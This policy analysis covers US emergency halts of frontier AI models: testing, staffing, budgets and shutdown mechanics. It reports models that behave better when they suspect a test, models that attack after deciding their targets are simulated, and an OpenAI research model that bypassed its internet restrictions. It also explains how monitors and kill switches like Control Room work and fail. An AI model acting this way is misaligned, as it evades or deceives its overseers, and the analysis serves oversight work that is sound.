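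*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and chose this situation because an earlier set of tests suggested it would be revealing. The result should still worry an agency, because anyone who had seen only the 7 percent would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest than it was.

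A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence that it is dangerous much less than evidence that it is safe. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, which shows that it had the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the network. When a model behaves badly, a developer may argue that it did so only because it thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this argument by recreating the July evaluation in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is fake.

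An agency can give a bad test result nearly full weight but should discount a clean one. It can rely somewhat more on clean results if it makes the tests look more like ordinary work and checks them against logs of real use, though few agencies can see those logs.

### Whether 72 hours is enough

Rasser proposes a statutory agency that could open a 72-hour emergency review of a credible, acute threat. The review could lead to a temporary order, followed by independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. Any order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

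Rasser describes the three-day review as triage of a single claim. Three days is too short to evaluate a frontier model from scratch, but the agency would already have results from testing the model before release, and would check whether the new report changed them.

For a jailbreak like Amazon's, this is realistic. A tester with the original prompts could repeat them on the same model within hours and try the same task on several other models, as Anthropic later did with eight. Testers probably could not have determined in three days whether the technique also worked on harder targets, but they could have reported that it worked and that its known results were minor. Officials had not publicly reported either finding as of 12 June.

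The breach of Hugging Face would have been much harder to judge, because stored test results would have helped little and reviewers would have had to read weeks of logs to work out what happened. A claim that a model helps novices make a biological weapon would be harder still, since a good test involves recruiting people and comparing how far they get with and without the model.

Stored results also go out of date quickly. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change its estimates without any new release, as the newer Mythos Preview did. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and the first strong models tested on it solved it every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes. A range that GPT-6.2 Astra always solves can show that another model matches it, but can hardly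 show that a later model is more capable.

Rasser cites the Commerce Department's testing centre, its past evaluations and its agreements with developers as evidence that the review would work. This record shows that the centre can test models, but not that it can do so in three days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is longer than 72 hours, even though the range was already built. Some of the 12 runs must have overlapped to fit into that period. The typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted 42.6 hours, so a 72-hour review with one copy of the range would have had time for only one attempt.

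The testing environment also has to be ready when an emergency arises. After the July incident, AISI, which by Rasser's account spends about ten times as much as its American counterpart, paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If an emergency claim about hacking had arrived in September, even AISI, one of the world's best-equipped public testers, might have been unable to check it safely.

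A 72-hour review is therefore a reasonable way to confirm or reject a narrow claim about a hosted model that the agency has tested recently. For anything broader, the agency will often not know the answer yet, and officials will have to decide under uncertainty.

### A rule for deciding

Expected cost gives a simple starting point. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the danger is real;
- *H* be the harm to expect, if it is real, during the time a halt would last;
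- *e* be the share of that harm that a halt would avert;
- *C* be the cost of the halt to everyone who relies on the model.

On average, a halt averts harm worth *p* × *e* × *H*. It is worth ordering when that exceeds *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halt costs $200 million, the harm would be $10 billion, and a halt would avert half of it. The threshold is then $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4 percent. If other available models offer attackers the same ability, so that stopping this one averts only a twentieth of the harm, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Evidence that would justify a halt in the first case falls far short in the second, even though the model is the same. This is why the comparison model matters so much, and why it mattered in June whether other public models could match what Amazon got out of Fable 5.

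Under the rule, how much a clean test should affect the decision depends on how likely the test is to catch a real danger. Suppose officials begin with *p* at 10 percent, above the 4 percent threshold, and the test comes back clean. If the test would catch a real danger nine times in ten, *p* falls to about 1 percent and they should leave the model running. If the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the test might catch a real danger only five times in ten. The same clean result then leaves *p* at about 5 percent, which is still above the threshold for a halt.

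No agency can now estimate all of these inputs well. Testing helps most with *p*, but mainly with the part that concerns a model's ability. It is much less certain whether anyone will use that ability or whether the model will misbehave outside a test. The estimate of *H* is the weakest of the four because it depends on who would attack what, and large harms from AI models are too rare to provide a base rate. AISI's decision not to measure help to human attackers leaves a gap in that estimate that no range can fill.

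An agency could estimate *e* much better than it does now by testing rival models on the same tasks. It would also need to know how soon open-weight models will catch up. According to AISI, they lagged the leading models by 6 to 10 months in tests during 2025. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, but warns that these may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability. A rival that is already available is a strong argument against a short halt. The prospect of an open-weight rival is a weak one, because even a lag of a few months is longer than a halt like the one in June.

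To estimate *C*, officials can ask a developer roughly how much revenue it would lose. The harm to its customers is harder to estimate, because a hospital or a security team may not know how much it depends on a model until the model is unavailable.

A rule with such uncertain inputs is easy to abuse. If an official sets *H* at $1 trillion and leaves the other illustrative figures unchanged, the threshold drops to 0.04 percent (1 in 2,500), which almost any rumour would meet. Serious people do worry about harms on that scale, so capping *H* would be arbitrary. Officials should instead have to write down their estimates and the evidence for each, so that a reviewer or a court can see which estimate drove the decision.

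Even a sensible threshold will produce many false alarms. If officials halted models whenever *p* reached 4 percent, and their estimates were accurate, the danger would turn out not to exist in 24 of every 25 cases right at the threshold. A developer may accept that many false alarms when restricting its own product. Before Astra's release, for example, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability, and a company may restrict its own model on such grounds. But a government that halts someone else's product has to justify the halt to a judge, and Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout.

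Temporary orders ease this conflict, and they make sense when a test that will finish within days could change *p* a great deal. Shortening a halt hardly moves the threshold by itself, because a halt half as long causes about half the loss but also averts about half the harm. Rasser's 30-day limit fits this reasoning well because officials could impose a restriction on weak evidence but could not keep it in place without stronger evidence.

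### Matching the measure to the finding

The 4 percent threshold applies only if the choice is between a full halt and nothing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the developer could instead block one kind of hacking task for $20 million, and that this would avert 40 percent of the $10 billion harm. Blocking the task is worth the cost when *p* exceeds 0.5 percent. A full halt would cost another $180 million and avert another $1 billion of harm, so the extra cost is justified only when *p* exceeds 18 percent. Between 0.5 and 18 percent, the milder measure is the better choice, so an agency that has not worked out its milder options will halt models too often.

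Rasser sets out a ladder that matches findings to measures. The last column adds the evidence that each step would reasonably need.

| Finding | Measure Rasser proposes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | Someone repeats the technique, and other models give similar help |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Release on conditions, narrower access, fuller logging | People do better at the harmful task with the model than without it |
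| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes | A strong result with safeguards off, and a bypass that works on hard tasks |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies | Signs that serious harm is under way or close, and that milder steps would fail |

The UK results put the Astra models partway to the third row of this ladder. AISI showed the high-risk ability with the safeguards off, but it did not show that a member of the public could get past the safeguards and keep going for the hours an attack takes. If somebody showed that, controlled access would be the natural response. OpenAI already has something like it in place. It says the model refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

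The ladder's main weakness is that its first three rows concern people who misuse a model. It has no lower step for a model that does something nobody asked for, as happened at Hugging Face. Patching a jailbreak or removing customers would not have helped there, because the models were working inside OpenAI.

AISI's response to its own July incident suggests what such a step could involve. The institute stopped only its riskiest evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, monitor runs in real time, and reconsider the design of its tests and test environments. An agency could require the same of a developer whose model had misbehaved internally, while letting customers keep using the developer's other models unless those showed the same fault.

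## Staff, money and computing: what agencies have and what the work requires

A 72-hour review is possible only if an agency already employs people who can carry it out. CAISI, which runs the government's unclassified tests, has roughly 30 staff and about $10 million a year. CISA, which would issue and check shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, has more than 2,000 employees, but they mainly defend networks, and DHS has published no count of those who work on frontier models. On simple assumptions, reviewing 20 major releases a year for three kinds of danger would take about 44 evaluators. With the people who build the tests, the total is probably 100 or more.

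### CISA's staff and leadership

CISA lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. That would leave roughly 2,000 to 2,400 people. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that those who left included members of CISA's red teams, who simulate attacks on networks. Of all CISA's staff, red team members probably had the skills closest to those needed to test a model's hacking ability.

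The administration has since proposed to shrink CISA further and to rebuild it. The White House's 2027 budget would cut $707 million and as many as 766 posts from the agency, which Axios describes as another quarter of the staff. The White House budget office wrote that the cut "refocuses CISA on its core mission", according to MeriTalk. But in March the acting director was planning about 300 "mission-critical" hires. On 3 June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that CISA probably needs around 2,800 people, and later that month he promised to refill about 600 jobs.

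These plans conflict. If 766 posts are a quarter of the total, CISA has about 3,060 posts on paper, many more than it has people. The cut might therefore remove mostly empty posts, but it would leave only about 2,300, about 500 below Mullin's figure.

By September, CISA had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) also describes a recovery in hiring. Few of the recruits are likely to test AI models, because the acting director's priorities include the agency's cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions.

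CISA had also gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the data company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Nick Andersen has been running the agency, but his legally limited time as acting director was running out by early November (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). LoSapio avoided questions about the budget and staffing at his confirmation hearing, according to Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. One Democratic and one Republican senator then planned to hold up his confirmation because of his comments about the attack on the Capitol, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan.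 6 remarks*.

Specialists have left too. CISA never replaced its chief AI officer, who departed in 2025. The head of its software vulnerability work planned to start another job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Five Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, how CISA's workforce has changed and which programmes have suffered. An answer might show how many people could work on a halt. For now, the public knows only that CISA helps to design the classified hacking tests and uses Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, and neither task suggests a large team.

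DHS set up two specialised AI bodies in 2024. The AI Corps aimed to recruit 50 people to help the department use AI in its own work, such as screening cargo, not to evaluate companies' models. There is no current public headcount for the corps. The AI Safety and Security Board brought in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies as advisers. In January 2025 DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. Executive Order 14409 assigns DHS's share of the work on frontier models to CISA and revives neither body.

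### Reconciling CAISSI's budget figures

Published figures for CAISSI's money range from $10 million to $30 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million a year | The most that Congress set aside for the centre in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $15 million | The 2026 money plus half of a $10 million federal loan |
| About $30 million since 2024 | Either two years' money plus the loan, or three years' money without it |
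| $27 million | The White House's request for 2027 |
| $20 million a year | The ceiling in a House bill covering 2027 to 2032 |

According to Egan and colleagues, the loan came in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, whose money agencies usually have to repay within five years. By November 2025 the fund had paid out almost 60 percent of the loan and NIST had repaid 20 percent. The researchers could not tell which account the repayments came from. If NIST takes them from CAISI's own budget, they would average $2 million a year, or a fifth of what the centre gets from Congress.

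The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The $30 million figure comes from Rasser, who does not break it down. All three years' money plus the loan would total $40 million, so Rasser may have left out either the 2026 money or the loan. The best figure for judging what the centre can afford to do each year is $10 million, which ABC News was still reporting in November.

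For 2027, NIST asked for $16 million on top of the centre's $11 million base, a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a June presentation to NIST's advisers, gives the total as $28 million. That figure seems to come from calculating the increase from the 2026 budget but adding it to the slightly higher 2027 base, so $27 million is the safer figure.

The extra money would pay for 34 posts, including five for evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. One stated purpose of the request is to address chemical and biological threats, but none of the job titles mentions biology or chemistry. NIST expects to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the money and four without it.

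CAISSI doesn't have this money yet. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress was still negotiating, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The White House also wants to cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million, so other NIST programmes would lose money as CAISSI gained it.

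A separate House bill would write the centre into law and cap its funding at $20 million a year, less than the White House requested. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to provide the money each year.

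BIS, which issued the June order, has a much larger budget. A Senate bill would give it $414.2 million for 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 15 times what the White House requested for testing AI, though only a small part of it concerns AI models because BIS controls exports of everything from chips to machine tools.

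CAISSI's small size makes it vulnerable to departures. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, about a tenth of the agency's roughly 30 staff, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### The NSA, the Energy Department and the UK institute

The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 and employs many skilled hackers, so it could probably assemble a team to test models' hacking ability faster than any other agency. That team would not be much help with biological dangers. The NSA's budget and headcount are secret, and outsiders cannot tell how many people it has assigned to the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 or how many models they could test at once.

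More is public about the Energy Department's computers than about its AI testers. Running the supercomputing centre at its Oak Ridge laboratory costs about $200 million to $300 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The department's laboratories also employ nuclear weapons scientists, whom CAISSI could not easily hire. IFP expects CAISSI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with partners such as DHS or the Energy Department. The partners' specialists have other jobs, so a plan that relies on them in an emergency needs a prior agreement to release them.

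Britain has put much more money into a single testing body than the United States has. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Rasser's estimate of a tenth implies about $100 million. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That looks too high, because American federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, and scaling up $80 million by that ratio gives a little over $300 million.

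In 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Its job advertisements that year offered up to £145,000 (about $190,000), including an allowance for technical specialists on top of normal civil-service pay. That is well below what leading AI companies pay, but AISI still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its record suggests that a government can attract good evaluators without matching company salaries if it gives them interesting work and enough colleagues. But even a large team's work can be interrupted, as when AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for a long time after the July incident.

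### What the proposals would buy

Think tanks have proposed budgets of three to fifteen times what CAISSI gets now.

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 34 new posts | Not separately priced |
| IFP, "limited" version | $26 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 100 | $5 million a year |
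| IFP, "equipped" version | $84 million | About 150 technical staff, judging by its costs | About $6 million a year, judging by its costs |
| FAS | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff | A secure cluster of 128 to 512 AI chips |

IFP divides $52 million of its $84 million among four programmes: $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing the results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government. At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 per technical employee, including benefits and overheads, the $52 million would pay for about 150 people if nearly all of it went on staff. The remaining $32 million would cover support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

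IFP's limited version would run basic tests for the most serious dangers. But it could not add AI-specific incident response to industry standards, the part of IFP's plan most relevant to a halt. IFP considers the White House request close to this version and notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. With $27 million, the government might therefore get better warnings of danger without being much better prepared to act on them.

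Egan and colleagues give the clearest account of who would do what. The 100 staff they propose include ten experts each in hacking, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models, plus 20 general AI scientists and ten information-security specialists. They also set aside $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel. Their breakdown doesn't list an emergency team, although the ten people under "other" could perhaps form one.

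The FAS plan puts more emphasis on emergencies, giving the centre a separate emergency-response directorate that could warn the president directly. It is also the most expensive, mainly because it includes a secure computing facility. The range of $67 million to $155 million is so wide that Congress would have to decide how many kinds of danger the centre should cover before choosing a figure.

### How many testers the work requires

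Suppose developers make 20 major releases a year, and eight evaluators spend four weeks testing each one for a single risk area, such as hacking. That takes 20 × 8 × 4 = 640 weeks of work. After leave and training, an evaluator might have 44 weeks a year for testing, so one risk area needs 640 ÷ 44, or about 15 people. CAISI evaluates three kinds of risk (hacking, biological and chemical), which would take about 44 people. A fourth team for models that misbehave on their own, as happened at Hugging Face, would raise the total to about 58.

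An agency would need more staff to have someone available to take a warning at any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and a person working 44 weeks of 40 hours covers 1,760 of them, so staffing one position day and night takes about five people.

The assumptions of 20 releases a year and four weeks for each fit the public record. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements with developers, or about 23 a year, although some may have covered the same model. Four weeks is just under the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. The assumption of eight evaluators is much less certain. The ten hacking experts in Egan and colleagues' plan could give each of 20 releases 22 person-weeks of work, compared with 32 in this estimate. At that rate, three areas would need 30 people instead of 44.

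Both totals leave out most of the work of building the tests, which for Zero Energy took five months. The official and think-tank budgets suggest two ways to allow for this:

- **NIST's planned reports.** From 2029 NIST expects its 34 extra posts to bring 12 published evaluations a year instead of five. That is nearly five posts for each additional report, and at that rate 20 releases would need about 97 people.
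- **IFP's division of costs.** IFP would spend about $1.80 on developing tests and standards for every dollar spent on running tests and monitoring progress. If 44 people ran the tests and the same ratio applied, another 79 would develop them, for a total of 123.

Both methods probably overstate the need, because NIST's new staff would also do research and IFP's developers would also write standards. But they still suggest that 44 people is far too few for an agency that has to keep its tests current. A reasonable estimate is 100 to 120 people, plus five for each seat staffed around the clock. At IFP's cost per employee, 100 to 120 people would cost $35 million to $42 million a year, excluding computing and outside contracts.

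CAISI has less than a third of that staff now, and some of its people write guidance or manage the office instead of testing models. At $350,000 each, 30 employees would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than the centre's yearly appropriation. The 34 new posts would roughly double its size. It could then probably run regular tests in two or three risk areas, but it would have few people left to update the tests.

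The average workload also understates the staff needed in the busiest weeks. If 20 releases a year arrived at random and each review took four weeks, three or more reviews would overlap about a fifth of the time. A group of 15 cannot supply three teams of eight. The overlaps could be worse in practice, since developers often release models soon after their rivals do. An agency with a fixed 30-day review window can't delay a review until staff are free, so it would have to test less thoroughly or borrow staff.

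### Pay and hiring

The White House request budgets $143,913 or $169,279 for each technical post at NIST. IFP assumes a midpoint salary of $195,200, the top of the government's general pay scale in Washington in 2025, and wants to pay senior researchers and team leaders more. Even the higher NIST salary is about $26,000 below IFP's midpoint. AI companies pay far more. Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers offered base salaries above $300,000, and employees could also receive shares.

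Congress and the administration have several ways to narrow the gap. Rasser and FAS recommend hiring through the excepted service, a category of federal jobs outside the usual competitive hiring rules. IFP notes that NIST can also use special pay scales for senior scientists. FAS also recommends retention bonuses and direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some steps in recruitment. For CISA, the most obvious route is the separate pay system for cybersecurity specialists that DHS launched in 2021. The AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA no additional tools.

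FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a more radical solution, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research centre. Outside contractors run such centres, so their staff are not civil servants and can earn more than the federal scale allows. But a new laboratory would take time to set up, and Commerce would still need enough experts of its own to judge the laboratory's findings.

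The government's treatment of its employees may be a bigger obstacle to hiring than pay. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic whom Bhakta interviewed, thinks that treatment over the past year has made the government an unattractive place to work. CAISI's director lost the job in April, within days of starting. An evaluator might accept half of a company's salary to do important public work, but is less likely to if the job could disappear when the political mood changes.

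### Clearances, borrowed staff and conflicts of interest

New staff need security clearances before they can see the NSA's classified tests or intelligence about foreign models. CISA announced its hiring plans in March and still had about 250 recruits waiting for clearances in September. An agency that began hiring after an alarming evaluation might wait six months or more before its new experts could read the evaluation's classified section. It would do better to clear a reserve of outside specialists in advance, even if it employed them only in emergencies.

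Borrowing staff from other agencies is faster than hiring. Rasser proposes taking people from the NSA and the national laboratories, many of whom already have clearances. Federal law also allows temporary transfers from universities and some non-profits. IFP sees these arrangements as stopgaps that could not sustain even its limited version of the centre. Borrowed staff suit a rare emergency better than routine testing, but the NSA would be least willing to lend its hackers during an emergency that involved hacking.

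Experts from AI companies bring valuable knowledge but may have conflicts of interest. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. An evaluator who left OpenAI and kept a large holding of its shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about OpenAI's models, which may be the ones the evaluator understands best. Selling amounts to another pay cut for someone who expects the shares to rise.

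Rasser would add cooling-off rules, which restrict where officials can work after they leave. These rules would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but they would also make recruitment harder, because the companies an evaluator tests are often the most likely to hire that evaluator next. A sensible compromise might apply the strictest rules to officials who recommend or order a halt, and lighter ones to the engineers who run the tests.

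### Secure computing

Running tests on a developer's servers costs little compared with employing the people who design the tests. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost AISI $168. This difference in cost is why the plans from IFP and from Egan and colleagues each devote less than a tenth of their budgets to computing.

The cost rises sharply if the government holds a model's weights itself, because it has to protect the computers that store them. FAS proposes a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, at most about 3 percent of the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. The cluster can be this small because examining a model takes far less computing than training one. FAS wants it to meet the highest level on a security scale devised by the research organisation RAND, which means it should withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The most sensitive machines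 would have no connection to outside networks.

Under the FAS plan, construction of the facility would begin only after 12 to 18 months. FAS suggests using the Energy Department's classified computers until then. It warns that without a sufficiently secure cluster, the centre could not hold the weights safely and would be much less able to evaluate frontier models.

That warning matters more for research than for most decisions about a halt, because testers can usually learn enough to inform those decisions from a version running on the developer's machines. A government that can't afford both testers and the cluster should hire the testers.

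### Whether AI can do the testing

All these staffing estimates could be too high, because AI could do some of the work. Evaluators already need AI to read their results. IFP describes staff reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run uses 73.1 million tokens, or roughly 55 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,650 hours to read them, which is two years of full-time work. Much of that is text the model read more than once, but a dozen such runs would still be too much to check by hand.

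AI may save even more time in building tests. Models now write much of the code at leading AI companies, and they could help create simulated networks, invent new tasks and look for mistakes like the faulty router in Zero Energy. If AI halved the work of building and running tests, the estimate of 100 to 120 people would fall to between 50 and 60. CAISSI could reach that number with the posts in the White House request.

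Other work would be harder to reduce. A study of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon has to recruit people and watch what they do. Staff also have to question the developer, weigh the harm a halt would do to hospitals and businesses, and defend the conclusion in court. An agency that can test more cheaply may sensibly spend the savings on more tests to catch rarer behaviour.

An agency also has to trust the AI that does the checking. A model might overlook the same faults as the model it is examining, especially if both come from one company. Using a rival company's model would help, and so would having people review a random sample of the checking model's judgements. Both cost much less than having people read everything, but the reviewers need to be as skilled as the evaluators they replace.

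More capable models also need closer supervision during tests. AISI has promised to monitor its riskiest runs as they happen. An AI monitor can watch for suspicious commands, but a person should be available to stop the test and contact anyone it has harmed. Long runs continue overnight, so keeping one person on duty at all times would take five people, a sixth of CAISI's current staff.

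## Carrying out a halt, checking compliance and restoring service

Once an official signs an order, the developer's engineers have to carry it out. In June Anthropic cut off its customers within five hours. Stopping a model completely takes more work, because a leading model runs in many places, some of which the developer does not own.

### What has to stop

A hosted model runs as many separate copies, each on a group of chips with the weights loaded in memory. Software at the front of the service passes each request to a free copy. The quickest way to stop the model is to make that software refuse all requests. Customers then lose access, but the copies stay loaded, and any employee who can reach them directly can still use the model. A more thorough halt clears the weights from the chips and locks the stored weights, so that loading them again requires approval from several people.

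Deleting the weights would be an even surer way to halt a model, but the AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them, and investigators would need them to find out what went wrong. While the weights exist, someone could restart the model at any time, so an agency has to keep checking for as long as its order lasts.

| Where the model runs | How to stop it | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
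| The developer's own service | Refuse requests, then clear the weights from the chips | Spare copies loaded for testing or backup |
| Cloud companies that resell access | The cloud company does the same on its own servers | Copies that the developer cannot switch off itself |
| Other companies' products | Cut off the product maker's access | Users who never knew which model they relied on |
| Agents in the middle of tasks | Stop their output, cancel their access keys and end the programs they started | Half-finished work |
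| Inside the developer | Stop training runs, tests and employees' tools | Snapshots saved earlier in training |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets DHS order "the covered entity at issue" to act, which reads as though one company ran the whole service. A cloud company that earned enough from the model might also be a covered entity, but DHS would probably have to send it a separate order.

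Nikki Bhargava, a Reed Smith partner whom TechTarget interviewed, thinks the bill is aimed at developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. Ordinary businesses further down the chain lack the technical means to stop the model itself.

Agents are harder to stop cleanly than chatbots. Suppose an agent is paying a hospital's suppliers when its model goes offline. It may have sent a payment without recording it, so the person who takes over could pay the same bill again. It may also have started a program that moves files or sends messages, and that program can keep running after the model stops. If the danger is a newly discovered jailbreak, the developer could refuse new tasks and let trusted customers' agents finish the ones they have begun. If the agents themselves are the danger, the developer has to cut them off immediately and sort out the unfinished work afterwards.

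### OpenAI's 35-second halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the company's account of its safeguards from training to release. OpenAI has built a central system, Control Room, to stop models running inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the research model's output stops within 35 seconds of Control Room being told to halt a job, which is a single piece of work such as a training run or a test.

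*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model reads the research model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the research model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. That software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of looking them up at every request, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

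Control Room also "fails closed", which means that frontier research models stop if the system breaks down or someone tampers with it. This design is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time. It would be riskier for a service that hospitals use, because a fault in the control system would take the service down.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. In September an OpenAI research model bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working 35-second switch would have prevented most of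 the delay, but not the first 18 minutes.

The system's scope is also limited. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering the company's research infrastructure, which may or may not include the models that employees use in their daily work, which have access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI has separate means of taking a model down from its public services and has given no comparable time for them. Control Room stops a model's output, so it would not undo a message the model had already sent, and it would not necessarily end a program the model had started on somebody else's computer.

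A faster shutdown would save an agency little time unless the agency could also decide faster. In June officials took about a day to decide, and even an instant shutdown by Anthropic would have shortened the episode by less than five hours.

### Published weights and foreign models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so an order could at most make American cloud companies stop hosting it. These companies could recognise the original file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. But a little further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, and cloud companies cannot see copies on private machines.

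The operator of a foreign company's hosted model could stop it, but may have no reason to obey a US agency. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, suggests that the government may need sanctions or other international remedies for such models. Sanctions could discourage American companies from dealing with the operator, but they would not stop the model from running abroad.

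Maldonado concludes that before the government restricts an American hosted model, it should show that open-weight and foreign models lack the same ability. This is a good rule for misuse, because an attacker can switch models, but a poor one for a model that acts on its own. If an agent inside an American company is breaking into other companies' systems, stopping it helps even if a Chinese model could do the same.

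### Who would lose a service

Hospitals, businesses and researchers were using Fable 5 at the time of the shutdown, according to British lawmakers whom Maldonado cites. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 at the same time. Neither fact shows how much harm the halt did, because an organisation can use a model every day and still manage without it.

The harm from a halt depends on what the model does and whether people can take over. A hospital would fall behind on paperwork if it used the model to draft letters, but it could miss an urgent case if it relied on the model to decide which scans a doctor reads first, especially if it no longer had staff to sort them by hand. A water company might lose only its customer-service chatbot, or it might lose an agent that adjusts its pumps, and federal offices vary in the same way. No federal agency has published a list of the services that would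 fail if a particular model stopped, so officials considering a halt would have to work much of this out during the emergency.

To find out who relies on a model, officials could start with the developer's records of its largest customers. Those records would not show hospitals that reach the model through a cloud company or inside another company's software. Asking the hospitals would help, but Bhargava says that even large companies don't always know when a supplier has switched on an AI function. Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their own AI uses, but these leave out national security systems, and an entry that names a software product may not identify the model inside it.

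Drills would reveal more of these hidden connections. A utility could block its access to a model for an hour on a quiet day, with staff standing by, and record what stops working. CISA could collect the results for each major model and ask suppliers to critical infrastructure which models their products depend on. Officials would then have a rough estimate, in advance, of the disruption a halt would cause and know which organisations to warn first.

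A backup reduces the harm only if it works and does not share the fault. The bill asks DHS to consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to an earlier version, but that version may have the same fault. A rival's model is less likely to have it, though the rival may not have enough spare chips for a sudden rush of customers. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers after June, which costs money but would make a future halt less harmful.

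### Checking that the model has stopped

When a company confirms that it has obeyed an order, the bill would require CISA to verify this through audit, telemetry (the records computers produce automatically as they work), inspection or another forensic review. Each method can find things the others miss.

| Check | What it can show | What it could miss | Skills it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests from outside | Whether ordinary customers can still use the model | Private customers and internal use | Basic programming, and accounts with each reseller |
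| Telemetry | Which models the chips are running, and for whom | Machines that send no records, or false ones | Experience of running large AI services |
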